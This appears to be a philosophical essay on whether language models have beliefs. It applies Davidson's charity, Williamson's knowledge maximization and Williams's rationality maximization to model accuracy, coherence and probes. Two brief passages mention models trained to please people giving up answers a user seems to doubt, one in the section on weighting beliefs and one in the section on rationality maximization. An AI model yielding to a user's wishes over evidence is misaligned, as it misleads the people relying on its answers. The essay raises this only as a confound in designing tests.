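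Another of his examples, which Båve quotes, makes the idea easier to accept. A man says there is a hippopotamus in his refrigerator. He adds that it is roundish, has a wrinkled skin and a pleasant juice, and that he squeezes two or three of them for breakfast. By this point he is clearly talking about oranges. He has said so many things that are false of hippopotamuses that it no longer makes sense to credit him with a belief about one.

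Colin McGinn's counterexample, which Båve finds persuasive, concerns ancient people who believed that the stars were holes in the dome of the sky, letting through light from outside. Their beliefs were still about the stars, even though they were completely wrong about what stars are. A defender of Davidson can reply that they were right about many other things, such as where each star appeared and which ones rose in summer. This reply is good, but it also weakens the flat-earth example. People who thought the Earth was flat had plenty of true beliefs about it from walking on it, digging it up and sailing along its coasts, without any astronomy.

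A belief about something that doesn't exist can also be intelligible. The Vikings accepted many sentences about Odin, and since Odin didn't exist, nearly all of them were untrue. Båve uses such cases to argue against the idea that, for each word a speaker uses, most of the sentences he accepts containing that word must be true. The Vikings can still meet a requirement to be mostly right across all their beliefs, because they were right about their ships, their cattle and the weather.

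### Most true beliefs and mostly true beliefs

Davidson's two arguments concern how much truth a speaker needs, while Wilson's rule concerns which interpretation makes the most of the speaker's sentences true. *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* (Jackman 2003) shows that the interpretation Wilson's rule selects can make most of a speaker's beliefs about someone false. Suppose a speaker has fifteen beliefs that he would express using the name "Aristotle". Seven are true of one man, and no more than six are true of anyone else. Wilson's rule makes that man Aristotle, although eight of the fifteen beliefs about him are then false. A rule requiring a majority to be true would reject this interpretation.

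Two interpretations can also both pass the threshold. If one scores 0.95 and another 0.90, and the threshold is 0.8, only a maximizing rule chooses between them. Jackman and Gibson both conclude that Davidson's arguments give no support to maximizing, because a speaker can have mostly true beliefs on an interpretation that is not the best available. But the hippopotamus case does give maximizing some support. "Orange" is a better translation than "hippopotamus" because it makes far more of what the man says true.

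An interpreter needs a threshold to decide whether a system has beliefs at all. A maximizing rule nearly always selects an interpretation, even for the machine that prints random sentences, since some dictionary will happen to make slightly more of them true than the others do. A threshold rule lets her conclude that even the best interpretation isn't good enough. Davidson never gave the threshold a number. "Largely" true suggests well over half, but it would be hard to justify choosing 0.8 over 0.7.

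For a language model that writes English, the ordinary reading of its words will usually score highest, apart from an occasional unusual use of a word like "billion". The agreement count is then nearly the same as the model's accuracy, and the remaining question is whether that accuracy is high enough.

The interpreter also has to decide whether to apply the threshold to everything the model holds true or to each subject separately. Suppose a model holds true twenty sentences about the obscure chemist, only three of which are true, but is right about most other things. If each subject has its own threshold, the model has no beliefs about the chemist, so the birth year it invented for him is not a false belief about him. If there is a single overall threshold, the model can have many false beliefs about him. The Odin case supports the overall threshold, although the flat-earth argument would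 support separate thresholds if very little of what the model held true connected the chemist's name with the man.

### How accurate current models are

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected fifty unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Each answer is hard to guess but easy to check, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. They gave the problems to five AI agents, which are models with tools such as code execution. Each agent tried the whole set once with web search and once without.

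| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 (98%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 (92%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 (68%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 (54%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 (42%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |

Because each agent had only one run per condition, differences of a few problems may be due to chance. The best models do about as well on a related test. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) covers 39 models and 75 quantum field theory problems, and the strongest models answered more than 95% correctly.

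Most of the failures that Chandra and colleagues describe were wrong answers, but a few were missing answers. With web search, Opus 5.5 repeatedly hit its output limit on one problem and never produced a valid answer. The agreement count covers only what a speaker holds true, so an interpreter should leave that problem out. If Opus answered all the others, its score rises from 46 of 50 to 46 of 49. Without search, GPT-6 Astra rejected two problems as impossible to solve. Those two belong in the count, because Astra made a claim about each problem and the claim was false.

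The two strongest models would pass any reasonable threshold on these problems. GLM 5.3 would fail most of them, but that wouldn't show it has no beliefs. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the fifty. A physicist made to guess at the rest would probably score lower than GLM, and nobody would doubt that she has beliefs. Her beliefs about her office, her family and most of physics would keep her overall share of true beliefs high. A fair score for GLM would also have to include the easy things it gets right.

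### How the sample changes the score

The choice of sentences can matter more than the choice of model. A model might be right on 98% of common questions, such as the capital of France, and on 40% of obscure ones, such as the birth years of minor chemists. If nine in ten of the sampled sentences are common knowledge, its score is 0.92. If half are, its score is 0.69. With a threshold of 0.8, the same model would count as having beliefs on the easier sample but not on the harder one.

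Davidson's "massive agreement" suggests a sample of mostly easy questions, since most of what people believe is too dull to mention and they are right about nearly all of it. But researchers usually test models on questions that some models get wrong, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them. Accuracy on such a test will generally underestimate the share of true beliefs that Davidson had in mind.

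An interpreter can also raise a score by adding trivial consequences of answers already on the list. The model that dates the chemist's birth to 1902 instead of 1911 will also label as true the claims that he was born after 1800, before 1950 and in the twentieth century. These claims are all true, even though they follow from its false answer. By adding enough claims like these, the interpreter can bring the score as close to 1 as she likes.

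Jackman's solution is to weight beliefs instead of counting them. One belief outweighs another if the speaker would keep it and give up the other on learning that one of the two was false. "John has exactly three dogs" then has as much weight as the endless series "John has more than one dog", "John has fewer than four dogs" and so on. A researcher could try this on a model by telling it that one of two statements it made is wrong and asking which. She would have to word the question neutrally, since a model trained to please people may give up whichever statement the user seems to doubt.

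A cautious model can also score higher by answering fewer questions. Suppose one model answers all of a hundred questions and gets 60 right, while another answers only fifty and gets 45 right. The second model scores 0.9 and the first 0.6, although the first has more right answers. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how reliable a speaker's beliefs are. The score is an odder test of whether the speaker has beliefs at all, because a model could pass by saying almost nothing.

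### Base models and encyclopedias

A base model continues a flat-earth pamphlet as readily as a textbook, so its score depends on which prompts the interpreter chooses. If she tried to be fair by choosing prompts in the same proportions as the training text, the score would mainly measure how accurate that text was. A base model trained on accurate text could then pass while one trained on inaccurate text failed, even if both worked in exactly the same way.

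An encyclopedia is an even harder case for the agreement variant. Nearly all its sentences are true on the ordinary reading, so it would score higher than most people, yet nobody thinks a book believes what is in it. The obvious reply is that the book's authors, not the book, hold the sentences true, so the sentences belong on the authors' lists. A book also has no behavior, and Davidson's own argument was about the "utterances and other behavior" of a creature.

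The reply is correct, but it doesn't depend on agreement. The interpreter has excluded the encyclopedia before counting, by deciding that printing a sentence is not a way of holding it true. A simple program would be harder to exclude. It could search the encyclopedia for any sentence a user typed and reply "yes" if it found the sentence and "no" if it found the negation. The program would assent to sentences, and almost everything it assented to would be true. If a high share of truths were enough for belief, the program would have beliefs about the whole of history and science. The agreement variant therefore makes it too easy to attribute beliefs, unless something else limits which systems it applies to.

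### When the model knows more than its interpreter

Wilson's rule is to maximize the number of true statements, but an interpreter can only count the statements she believes are true. The difference hardly matters when Kurt talks about the weather, since he and the interpreter can both see the rain, but it matters a great deal when a model is better informed than the person assessing it.

Chandra and colleagues first judged that GPT-6 Astra had made errors on several problems besides the one it ultimately got wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts who had contributed those several problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answers to all of these problems turned out to be right. The interpreters had mistaken the model's true answers for false ones.

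An interpreter who followed the agreement variant mechanically would respond to a disagreement by looking for a reading of the model's symbols that brought its answer into line with the expert's. Such a reading is sometimes correct. In two other problems, Chandra and colleagues found that the question had not fully specified its mathematical conventions, and they accepted answers in any convention the agents had chosen. That was a sound use of Quine's advice, because the apparent errors came from a difference of language. But if an interpreter had explained away Astra's disagreement with a faulty solution in this way, she would have misread a correct answer to make it agree with a wrong one.

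She can't tell from the count alone whether to revise her translation, her opinion of the speaker or her own beliefs. The physicists could tell because they could redo the calculations. That will become harder as models take on problems that few people can check. Mistaken answer keys occur in other sets of problems too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks and found that some of the evaluations were broken.

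Agreement can hide errors too. The experts re-examined solutions when a strong model disagreed with them. If a model and an expert had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched, the score would have gone up, and nobody would have had a reason to look again. This is a risk for models trained on experts' writing, since they can learn the experts' misconceptions along with their knowledge.

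One way to save the rule is to replace the interpreter's opinion with the truth, so that the right interpretation makes most of the speaker's sentences true whether or not anyone can tell. Jackman thinks this is closer to what Wilson intended, since Wilson was explaining what makes a name refer to someone, not how people find out. On this version, Astra's answers counted in its favour all along. But a person applying the rule can only estimate how many of the sentences are true, and her estimate will be least reliable on the subjects where the model is right more often than she is.

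### Celia and Elsie

Even an interpreter who knew every truth would sometimes misinterpret people by maximizing the truth of their beliefs. The philosopher Timothy Williamson showed this in 2007 with a case that Al-Khalfa discusses at length in *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge*. Emanuel sees a stranger, Celia, standing some distance away. He forms detailed beliefs about her character and life history from looking at her face. None of them are true of Celia, but by coincidence they are all true of Elsie, a woman Emanuel has never seen or heard of.

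Suppose Emanuel is looking at Celia and accepts ten sentences about her character and past that are false of her but true of Elsie. He also accepts "She is standing in front of me", which is true only of Celia. Ten of the eleven sentences are true if "she" refers to Elsie, but only one is true if it refers to Celia. Maximizing truth therefore means interpreting "she" as Elsie, which is absurd, because Emanuel is talking about the woman in front of him and is wrong about her. Williamson calls this "a descriptive theory of reference gone mad".

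He proposed maximizing knowledge instead of truth. Emanuel can see Celia, so he knows that she is standing in front of him. He knows nothing about Elsie, because his description fits her only by luck. Maximizing knowledge therefore favors Celia over Elsie, which is the right result.

A language model could easily produce a case like Emanuel's. Suppose a user asks about the obscure chemist and the model invents a career for him, with a birthplace, a university and a prize. There have been so many chemists that the invented career might happen to fit another one quite well. An interpreter who maximizes true statements would then have to say that the model was correctly describing this other man, whereas one who maximizes knowledge can say that it was talking about the chemist the user named and got him wrong.

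Choosing the interpretation on which a speaker knows the most can also give a name what intuitively seems the wrong referent. Al-Khalfa adapts a case of Saul Kripke's in which a speaker meets a butcher called Jones at a market. The next day, the speaker sees Smith raking leaves in the distance, mistakes him for Jones and accepts the sentence "Jones is raking leaves". Intuitively, "Jones" still refers to Jones and the sentence is false. But the speaker can see that the man is raking leaves, so if "Jones" referred to Smith, the sentence would express something the speaker knows. In Al-Khalfa's simplest version, which has eight sentences, four express knowledge if "Jones" refers to Jones and six do if it refers to Smith.

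The result improves if the interpreter counts the facts the speaker knows rather than the sentences that express them, because several sentences can express the same fact. Jones then wins four to two. But when Al-Khalfa adds what the speaker learns by watching Smith, and some sentences about "that guy" at the market, the score is tied at seven. The result again depends on which sentences the interpreter happens to include. Al-Khalfa argues that maximizing true belief has the same problems, so they are no reason to return to it.

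### Whether a model's right answers are knowledge

To apply Williamson's repair to a model, an interpreter must decide which of its true statements express knowledge and which are lucky guesses. Suppose the obscure chemist was born in 1902, the year the model gives in 40% of its answers. When the model gives that year, it is right by luck, since another draw would probably have produced a false answer. Most philosophers hold that someone who could so easily have been wrong does not know. An interpreter who only counts agreements would treat this answer the same as the model's answer about the capital of France, which would be right every time.

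Right answers with bad reasoning are harder to classify. In the quantum field theory tests, some models reached correct answers that their written reasoning did not logically support. If a student did this in an exam, a teacher might suspect a guess or a memorized result. A model may also have reached the answer by a reliable process inside the network and then written a poor account of it. Whether such an answer is knowledge depends on whether knowing requires good reasons that one can state, or only a reliable way of getting things right. On the second view, being right on more than 95% of problems that are hard to guess is strong evidence of knowledge.

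People know a great deal only because they have read it or heard it from others. Charles never saw Caesar cross the Rubicon, and neither did his history teacher. If he knows that it happened, he knows through a chain of writers that leads back to witnesses. A model trained on the same histories is at the end of a similar chain. Some people will say that the model knows nothing and only repeats, since nearly everything it gets right comes from text, but this argument would also apply to what Charles knows about Caesar.

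The comparison is weaker where the texts are unreliable. A careful reader gives more credit to a good history than to a rumour. A model that absorbed popular mistakes as readily as facts would often be right only because most of its texts were, which is a less secure basis for knowledge. Post-training for truthfulness may help, and so may anything the model has learned about which kinds of writing tend to be accurate. To look for evidence that the model gives more weight to reliable texts, an interpreter can check whether it repeats a common misconception that good reference works correct.

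She can also check whether a model knows when a truth it remembers applies. One of the physics problems concerned a four-dimensional space-time, but the relevant published paper gave formulas for five dimensions. The formulas were correct for five dimensions, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used them unchanged and got the wrong answer, even though both had web search. An agent that solved the problem had to work out what changes with the number of dimensions, which is better evidence that it knew the physics than quoting the paper correctly would have been.

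Knowledge is still no easier than truth to use as a test of whether a system has beliefs at all. On the usual view, knowing something requires believing it, so an interpreter who counts what a model knows has already assumed that it has beliefs. Williamson would have her settle beliefs and meanings together, choosing the combination that gives the speaker the most knowledge. But if she may attribute beliefs wherever they would amount to knowledge, she can attribute them to the program that looks up sentences in an encyclopedia, since its answers also come from reliable writers and are almost always right.

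## Interpreting by maximizing coherence

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* gives an example in which nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an odd or an even number of stars, but everyone knows it must be one or the other. An interpreter can therefore tell that a speaker who holds both answers true is mistaken, without knowing the right answer herself. This makes coherence an attractive standard for models that answer questions few people can check.

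### Davidson's two principles

Davidson later divided charity into two principles. Under the principle of coherence, the interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons according to the laws of logic. Under the principle of correspondence, she assumes that he believes what she would believe in his position.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the interpreter uses the principle of coherence to find the logical structure of a language. Suppose Kurt never accepts "Es regnet" and "Es regnet nicht" together, and accepts "Es regnet und es ist kalt" only when he accepts each half. The interpreter can then guess that "nicht" means "not" and "und" means "and" before she knows what "regnet" means.

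The interpreter needs the principle of correspondence to connect Kurt's words with the weather. If she swapped rain and snow throughout her translation of German, his beliefs would fit together just as well, and she could discover the error only by looking out of the window. Correspondence applies most strictly to sentences like "Es regnet", which are about things the speaker can see at the time. On less immediate subjects, she can more easily explain how he could reasonably believe something she thinks is false.

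Davidson used both principles, so the coherence variant is only part of his view, but he regarded coherence as necessary for having thoughts at all.

Someone interpreting a language model already knows the ordinary meanings of "not" and "and", so she doesn't need the principle to discover them. She can use it to test whether the model's answers fit together well enough to be beliefs.

### Three standards of coherence

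The least demanding standard is that the sentences a speaker holds true should not contradict one another. They have to be checked all together, not just in pairs. For example, a model might hold true that the obscure chemist was born in 1902, that he died in 1950, and that he died aged 60. Any two of these could be true, but not all three.

A stricter standard also requires the speaker to draw obvious conclusions. A model that believes the chemist was born in 1902 and died in 1950 should also believe that he died before he was fifty. The standard is limited to obvious conclusions because any set of beliefs has infinitely many consequences. Mathematicians, for example, accept the axioms of arithmetic without believing everything that follows from them.

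The most precise standard applies to credences, which should obey the laws of probability. For any claim p and its negation,

cr(p) + cr(not-p) = 1

A credence in "p and q" should also be no higher than the credence in p alone. Probabilism is the view that credences ought to obey these laws.

A model's credences can satisfy probabilism even when the sentences it holds true fail the standard of drawing obvious conclusions. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 in each of ten unrelated claims. If it treats them as independent, its credence that all ten are true should be 0.95^10, or about 0.6. If holding a sentence true requires a credence of at least 0.9, the model holds each claim true but not the obvious conclusion that they are all true. Its credences are still exactly right, since ten fairly safe claims can easily include a false one. An interpreter who has access to credences should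 judge those first, because a threshold can make sensible caution look like a failure of logic.

### A model whose credences add up to 1.15

In the earlier example, the model had a credence of 0.7 that the chemist was born in 1902. Suppose an interpreter now measures its credence that he was not born in 1902 and gets 0.45. The two add up to 1.15, which is 0.15 too much. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) discusses a measure of incoherence that squares this gap:

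(0.7 + 0.45 − 1)² = 0.0225

A person with these credences could lose money. She would think it fair to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the chemist was born in 1902, and 45 cents for one worth a dollar if he wasn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she would spend $1.15 to get $1 back. This argument is less persuasive as a criticism of a model, which can't collect the winnings and may not care about money.

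Another argument needs no money. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, apply a result that the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. It measures inaccuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. If the interpreter lowers both of the model's credences by 0.075, they add up to 1 and the score improves whatever the chemist's birth year was:

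| | Score with credences of 0.7 and 0.45 | Score with credences of 0.625 and 0.375 |
|---|---|---|
| He was born in 1902 | 0.2925 | 0.28125 |
| He was not born in 1902 | 0.7925 | 0.78125 |

Joyce showed that incoherent credences can always be improved in this way. A believer who aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent, even if she does not know which claims are true.

The improvement is small, though. The chemist was born in 1911, so the repaired credences still score 0.78, which is poor. Another model might have credences of 0.1 that he was born in 1902 and 0.8 that he wasn't. These are incoherent because they add up to only 0.9, but they score much better, at 0.05. The agreement variant would favour this second model, while the coherence variant would favour the first model after its repair.

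The interpreter must also word her questions carefully. If she asks "Is it the case that he was not born in 1902?", the answer "no" could mean either that he was born in 1902 or that he wasn't. Some of the extra 0.15 might come from this ambiguity. She could check by asking whether the sentence "He was not born in 1902" is true or false. A gap that remained under several clear wordings would be better evidence that the credences themselves were incoherent.

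### Irrational and arational systems

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish irrational systems, which break the norms of rationality, from arational ones, to which those norms don't apply. A person is irrational if they believe both that Paris is in France and that it isn't. A toaster is arational because it has no beliefs that ought to be consistent.

They argue that base models are generally arational. The training text contains both astronomy textbooks and flat-earth pamphlets, so a network that reproduces the contradictions between them is doing what its developers trained it to do. People learn from the world, which contains no contradictions even when the evidence about it conflicts. Once a model is trained to be truthful, the norm of consistency applies to it, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Joyce's argument then also applies to its credences.

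It is hard to tell how well a post-trained model follows that norm. When it contradicts itself, it may be failing to be truthful, or it may be accurately reproducing its training text. Researchers could distinguish the two if they knew how inconsistent the text was, but there is too much of it for anyone to check. No known method can quickly check even simple logical formulas for consistency in every case.

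Hofweber and colleagues describe a 2024 companion study, led by Peter Hase, that avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on partly artificial text. The researchers controlled how coherent the text was, and the model's probabilities tracked its degree of incoherence. Hofweber and colleagues take this as largely favourable evidence that rational norms are effective in models. But one would expect the same result from a network that had only learned to reproduce its training text, including the contradictions.

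The same study examined model editing, in which researchers alter a network's weights to replace a particular belief. Suppose they change the chemist's birth year from 1902 to 1911. A coherent model would also have to change its answers about his age at death and whether he was alive in 1905. An ideal reasoner would adjust every related credence by the laws of probability, and the editing methods of the time fell far short of that standard. Their failure is weak evidence about the model's coherence before the edit, since the researchers imposed the change from outside, and a person with one surgically implanted false memory might be just as confused.

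Davidson distinguishes an irrational believer from a system without beliefs by how much incoherence there is, whereas Hofweber and colleagues distinguish them by what the system's states are for. The two views differ on a model that its developers trained to be truthful but that constantly contradicts itself. Hofweber and colleagues could call it irrational, while Davidson would say that it has no beliefs and so can't be irrational. The views also differ on a base model whose training text happened to be consistent, which Hofweber and colleagues would still call arational.

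### Tests inside the network

An interpreter can look for coherence inside a model as well as in its answers. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for a pattern of activations that a network uses to mark sentences as true or false. They think a model's behaviour alone is a poor guide to its beliefs.

The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that uses the network's activations, but not the sentence itself, to predict whether the network treats the sentence as true. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum of the activations. If one set of weights works, researchers can think of truth as a direction in the space of activations, with true sentences further along it than false ones.

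Herrmann and Levinstein set four criteria for counting such a pattern as belief-like. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four. They trained linear probes on the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer, and on individual attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

| Criterion | What it requires | Result in Mendozza and Søgaard |
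|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The pattern marks sentences correctly on subjects where the model should know the answer | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | The marks are consistent across negations, combinations and rewordings | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | The same pattern works on different subjects | Present when the probes learned from varied data |
| Use | The model relies on the pattern to decide what to write | Altering the pattern reliably changed behaviour |

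The coherence criterion covers equivalent sentences as well as contradictions. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same mark because they describe the same situation. Herrmann and Levinstein also want beliefs to be "rich", so that a method that finds a model's attitudes to "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also find its attitude to the two sentences joined by "and".

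Early probes failed this criterion. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were very accurate on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even after they trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

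That failure may have been due to the probes rather than the models. A probe can learn to recognize a feature that correlates with truth in its training sentences, such as familiarity, and then fail on sentences where that correlation doesn't hold. The network might still have a coherent way of marking truth that the probe missed. The measure of incoherence in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* has the same ambiguity. If no probe gives consistent answers about a group of related claims, the model may have no beliefs about them, or researchers may not have found the right probe.

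A probe can also be coherent without tracking the model's beliefs. A probe that gives every claim a credence of 0.5 is perfectly coherent about claims and their negations, so researchers who train probes for coherence also have to reward credences far from 0.5. Even then, the probe could be tracking something else. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of whether a sentence is true in some possible world. Every possible world is consistent, so such a probe would pass any test of consistency. They therefore also require accuracy and use.

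Mendozza and Søgaard's result on use is therefore as important as their result on coherence. If a network marks "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, pushing that mark towards false should, for example, make the model stop recommending an umbrella for a wet walk. If researchers could alter a pattern without changing what the model wrote, there would be little reason to call it a belief, however coherent it was.

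*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also tests whether a model's beliefs fit together as a formal theory of probability requires. It covers factual subjects in which some statements are true, some false and some neither. It reports little exact coherence, which is unsurprising because nobody trained the models to keep a single consistent set of probabilities. It argues that approximate coherence is enough to make the theory useful, and that departures from exact coherence are worth studying because they help show which beliefs new information is likely to change.

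### Which models are coherent enough

These results suggest that large models are moderately but not perfectly coherent. An interpreter can't require perfect coherence, because that standard would deny beliefs to ordinary people. Most people hold some conflicting beliefs without noticing, and psychologists have found many situations in which people's judgements violate the rules of probability.

If the coherence variant requires only as much coherence as people can achieve, it probably justifies attributing beliefs on familiar subjects to the default assistant of a good post-trained model. The assistant will say that Paris is the capital of France, deny that Lyon is, and, if told that the French president's official residence is in Paris, conclude that it is in the capital. The variant doesn't justify attributing beliefs on every subject. The older model that contradicted itself about the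 periodic table, for example, was not coherent enough on that point to have a settled belief.

For a base model, the result depends on whom we treat as the believer. The network is too inconsistent to count as a single believer, because it continues some texts with claims that the Earth is round and others with claims that it is flat. But a long continuation of one flat-earth pamphlet might be quite consistent. Its imagined writer might explain why ships seem to sink below the horizon, why the Earth's shadow on the Moon has a curved edge during a lunar eclipse, and why astronomers lie about both. The coherence variant could then justify attributing beliefs to that writer, though not to the network.

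The coherence variant handles the program that looks up sentences in an encyclopedia better than the agreement variant does. The program assents to "Paris is in France" and to "Proust was a French author", but not to the two joined by "and" unless that exact sentence is in the encyclopedia. Because it fails to draw even obvious conclusions, the coherence variant gives us little reason to attribute beliefs to it.

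A more elaborate program could get round this by storing a sensible answer to every possible question. Philosophers call such a machine Blockhead, after Ned Block, who used it as a counterexample to behavioural tests of intelligence. It would be as coherent as the person who wrote its answers, which shows that coherent answers alone don't guarantee beliefs. Language models can't work this way. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and a network with 70 billion weights can't come close to storing an answer to each. Whatever coherence a model has must therefore come mostly from computation.

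### The consistent fiction

If coherence is all that matters, an interpreter has no way to penalize a speaker whose sentences are unconnected to the world. A long novel can be free of contradictions, so she would have as much reason to treat its sentences as beliefs as she would those of a careful history. The same is true of a consistent career that a language model has invented for a chemist.

The same problem arises when an interpreter already knows that someone has beliefs and wants to know which ones. *Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) develops an example based on an argument of Lewis's. Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of his reach. He hits the near end, the notes fly up, and he catches them. The natural explanation is that he wants to be rich and believes that hitting the seesaw will get him the money.

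But Karl could also believe that the world behaves normally only within a few hundred miles of him, in what Williams calls his bubble, and is completely different beyond it. He would then want to be rich in a world like that and believe that hitting the seesaw will make him so. These bizarre beliefs and desires are as consistent as the ordinary ones and explain the same action. An interpreter can construct them by replacing each of Karl's ordinary attitudes towards normal worlds with the same attitude towards matching bubble worlds.

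Williams shows that the trick doesn't work on every theory of rational choice. Lewis's original argument fails on the theory Lewis held, though Williams suggests ways to extend it. The puzzle is still serious for interpretationists, because they say that the right interpretation makes Karl's beliefs what they are. If two very different interpretations are equally good, it is unclear what makes the ordinary one right.

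Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, gives a version in which Lucy, who is in Leeds, signs a document to buy a house in York. Ordinarily, we would say she believes the house exists and wants to own it. On the paranoid interpretation, she believes that nothing exists beyond her immediate surroundings, but that a house will be there when she arrives on Tuesday. She signs because she wants to sleep there that night. These beliefs are consistent, she updates them correctly as she travels, and her actions serve her desires.

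An interpreter could do something similar with a language model. When the model says that Paris is the capital of France, she could take it to believe only that reliable books say so, and to have no beliefs about France itself. If she treats all its statements this way, and the books she has in mind are consistent with one another, the beliefs she attributes to it will be just as coherent as on the ordinary interpretation, and she will predict the same answers from them. She therefore can't use coherence to decide whether the model has beliefs about the world or only about what people have written.

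### Rationality maximization

Williams's solution is to require a rational person's beliefs to be reasonable responses to their evidence, as well as to fit together. On his theory, which Siantonas calls rationality maximization, the correct interpretation of someone is the one that makes best sense of how they are disposed to act given their experience.

Siantonas illustrates the theory with his habit of checking the BBC Sport website. He might check it because he wants to know the football scores and believes the site reports them. Or he might check it because he wants anteaters to belch and believes that checking the site will make them. Either pair of attitudes would explain the habit. But his experience gives him good reason to think the site reports football scores, and strong reason to doubt that it affects anteaters.

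Lucy's case has the same solution. Given her visit to York and everything else she has experienced, she ought to believe that the city is still there. The paranoid interpretation makes her consistent but unreasonable. However, an interpreter could also take Lucy to have no opinion on whether the house exists when nobody she can see is near it. The theory can rule this out only with a strong view of what evidence requires, on which it is more rational for her to believe that the house exists than to suspend judgement.

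The theory also differs from the agreement variant. In Imperfect Cognitions' *the nature of representation interview* (2015), Williams says that attributing more accurate but unjustified beliefs does not improve an interpretation. Suppose the chemist was born in 1911, but a model has seen nothing about his birth year. An interpretation on which the model believes, without support, that he was born in 1911 would portray the model as more accurate but no more rational.

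Williams connects this standard with the purpose of attributing beliefs. If someone is rational, other people can give her reasons and expect her to respond to them, so finding a rational pattern in her behaviour shows that they can reason with her. An interpreter can also test whether a model responds to reasons. If it answers that the chemist was born in 1902, she might show it a good biographical dictionary that gives the year as 1911 and see whether it changes its answer. In another conversation, she could say only that she dislikes 1902. A model that gave up its answer as readily in both conversations would be responding to her wishes and not to reasons.

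Maximizing rationality won't by itself establish whether a system is rational enough to have beliefs, just as maximizing truth couldn't establish whether it was accurate enough. *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023) attributes a fairly modest requirement to Lewis. On this reading, our ordinary understanding of people includes a presumption that they are more or less rational, which can be overturned in particular cases. A system could then have beliefs even if it responded badly to some of its evidence.

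Blockhead is a harder case for Williams, since it would respond to evidence exactly as a rational person does. His original answer was that beliefs require separate inner states that lead from experience to action, and Blockhead has only a list of responses. But this requirement might also have excluded some neural networks, which need not have a separate state for each belief. *Reply to Critics* (Williams 2021) accepts that a being with Sally's conscious life could share her beliefs even if its hidden processing were done by such a network, and that his account needs revising to allow for this. He still denies that a creature whose hidden processing was a giant lookup table would share her beliefs, however rich its experience and behaviour. So the lack of a separate inner state for each belief is no longer a reason to deny that a language model has beliefs, though for Williams it would still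 matter how the model produces its answers.

Some philosophers doubt that rationality can settle whom a belief is about. In Siantonas's example, Sarah remembers a red-haired acquaintance who was always talking about his squash team. Robbie is the only person she has met who fits this memory. But if an interpreter took her to be thinking of Bob, a red-haired man she has never seen, it would still seem rational for her to trust her memory, which is usually reliable. Williamson would say that she can know what she remembers only about Robbie. Siantonas thinks Williams can give the same answer if he allows facts outside Sarah's head to affect what it is rational for her to believe. Someone interpreting a model would likewise have to consider which chemist the model's information came from, as well as whether its statements about him were consistent.

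### What counts as a model's evidence

An interpreter can't apply rationality maximization to a model without first deciding what the model's evidence is. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that present models have evidence in the relevant sense. People get evidence by observing the world and learning from others, while a language model has no perception of its own. The researchers conclude that norms about how beliefs should change in response to evidence don't yet apply to language models, though norms of consistency do apply to truthful ones.

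The text in a model's prompt plausibly counts as evidence, because the model's answers change in response to it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives some idea of how well a network can track what a prompt implies. It used artificial text from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and output symbols with probabilities that depend on the state.

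Suppose such a source can be in a wet state, in which it prints R 80% of the time, or a dry state, in which it prints R 30% of the time. An observer who thinks the two states equally likely and then sees an R should raise her credence in the wet state to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

She should then allow for the chance that the source has changed state, and repeat the calculation with the next symbol. The study calls the resulting probabilities a belief state. It gave ordinary language models long sequences from 40 such sources. For each sequence, it trained linear probes on 1,000 tokens to recover the ideal observer's belief state from the model's activations, then tested them on the other 4,000.

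They could, and the study also ruled out the simpler explanation that the probes were only picking up the network's predictions of the next symbol, which carry some information about the hidden state. The probes recovered more information than those predictions would provide, and across the 40 sources the extra amount followed what the theory implied. For one source, the predictions already contain all the information about the hidden state, and the probes found nothing extra, as expected.

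This is good evidence that a network can combine the information in a prompt almost ideally. It doesn't show that the network has beliefs about rain, since the hidden states are those of a source of symbols, not of the weather. But it weakens the case that nothing in a language model resembles responding to evidence.

Williams's own account of experience adds the condition that Sally's experience of a tomato is evidence of a tomato only if it has the function of being produced by things like tomatoes. If an exact copy of Sally formed by chance in an empty universe, its experience would lack that function and so give it no reason to believe in a tomato. On this account, whether a prompt is evidence depends on the role that reading it has in the system. A base model reads a weather report in order to continue it, so the report is at best evidence about the text to come. For a post-trained model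 that its developers rewarded for using search results to answer correctly, a weather report is more plausibly evidence about the weather.

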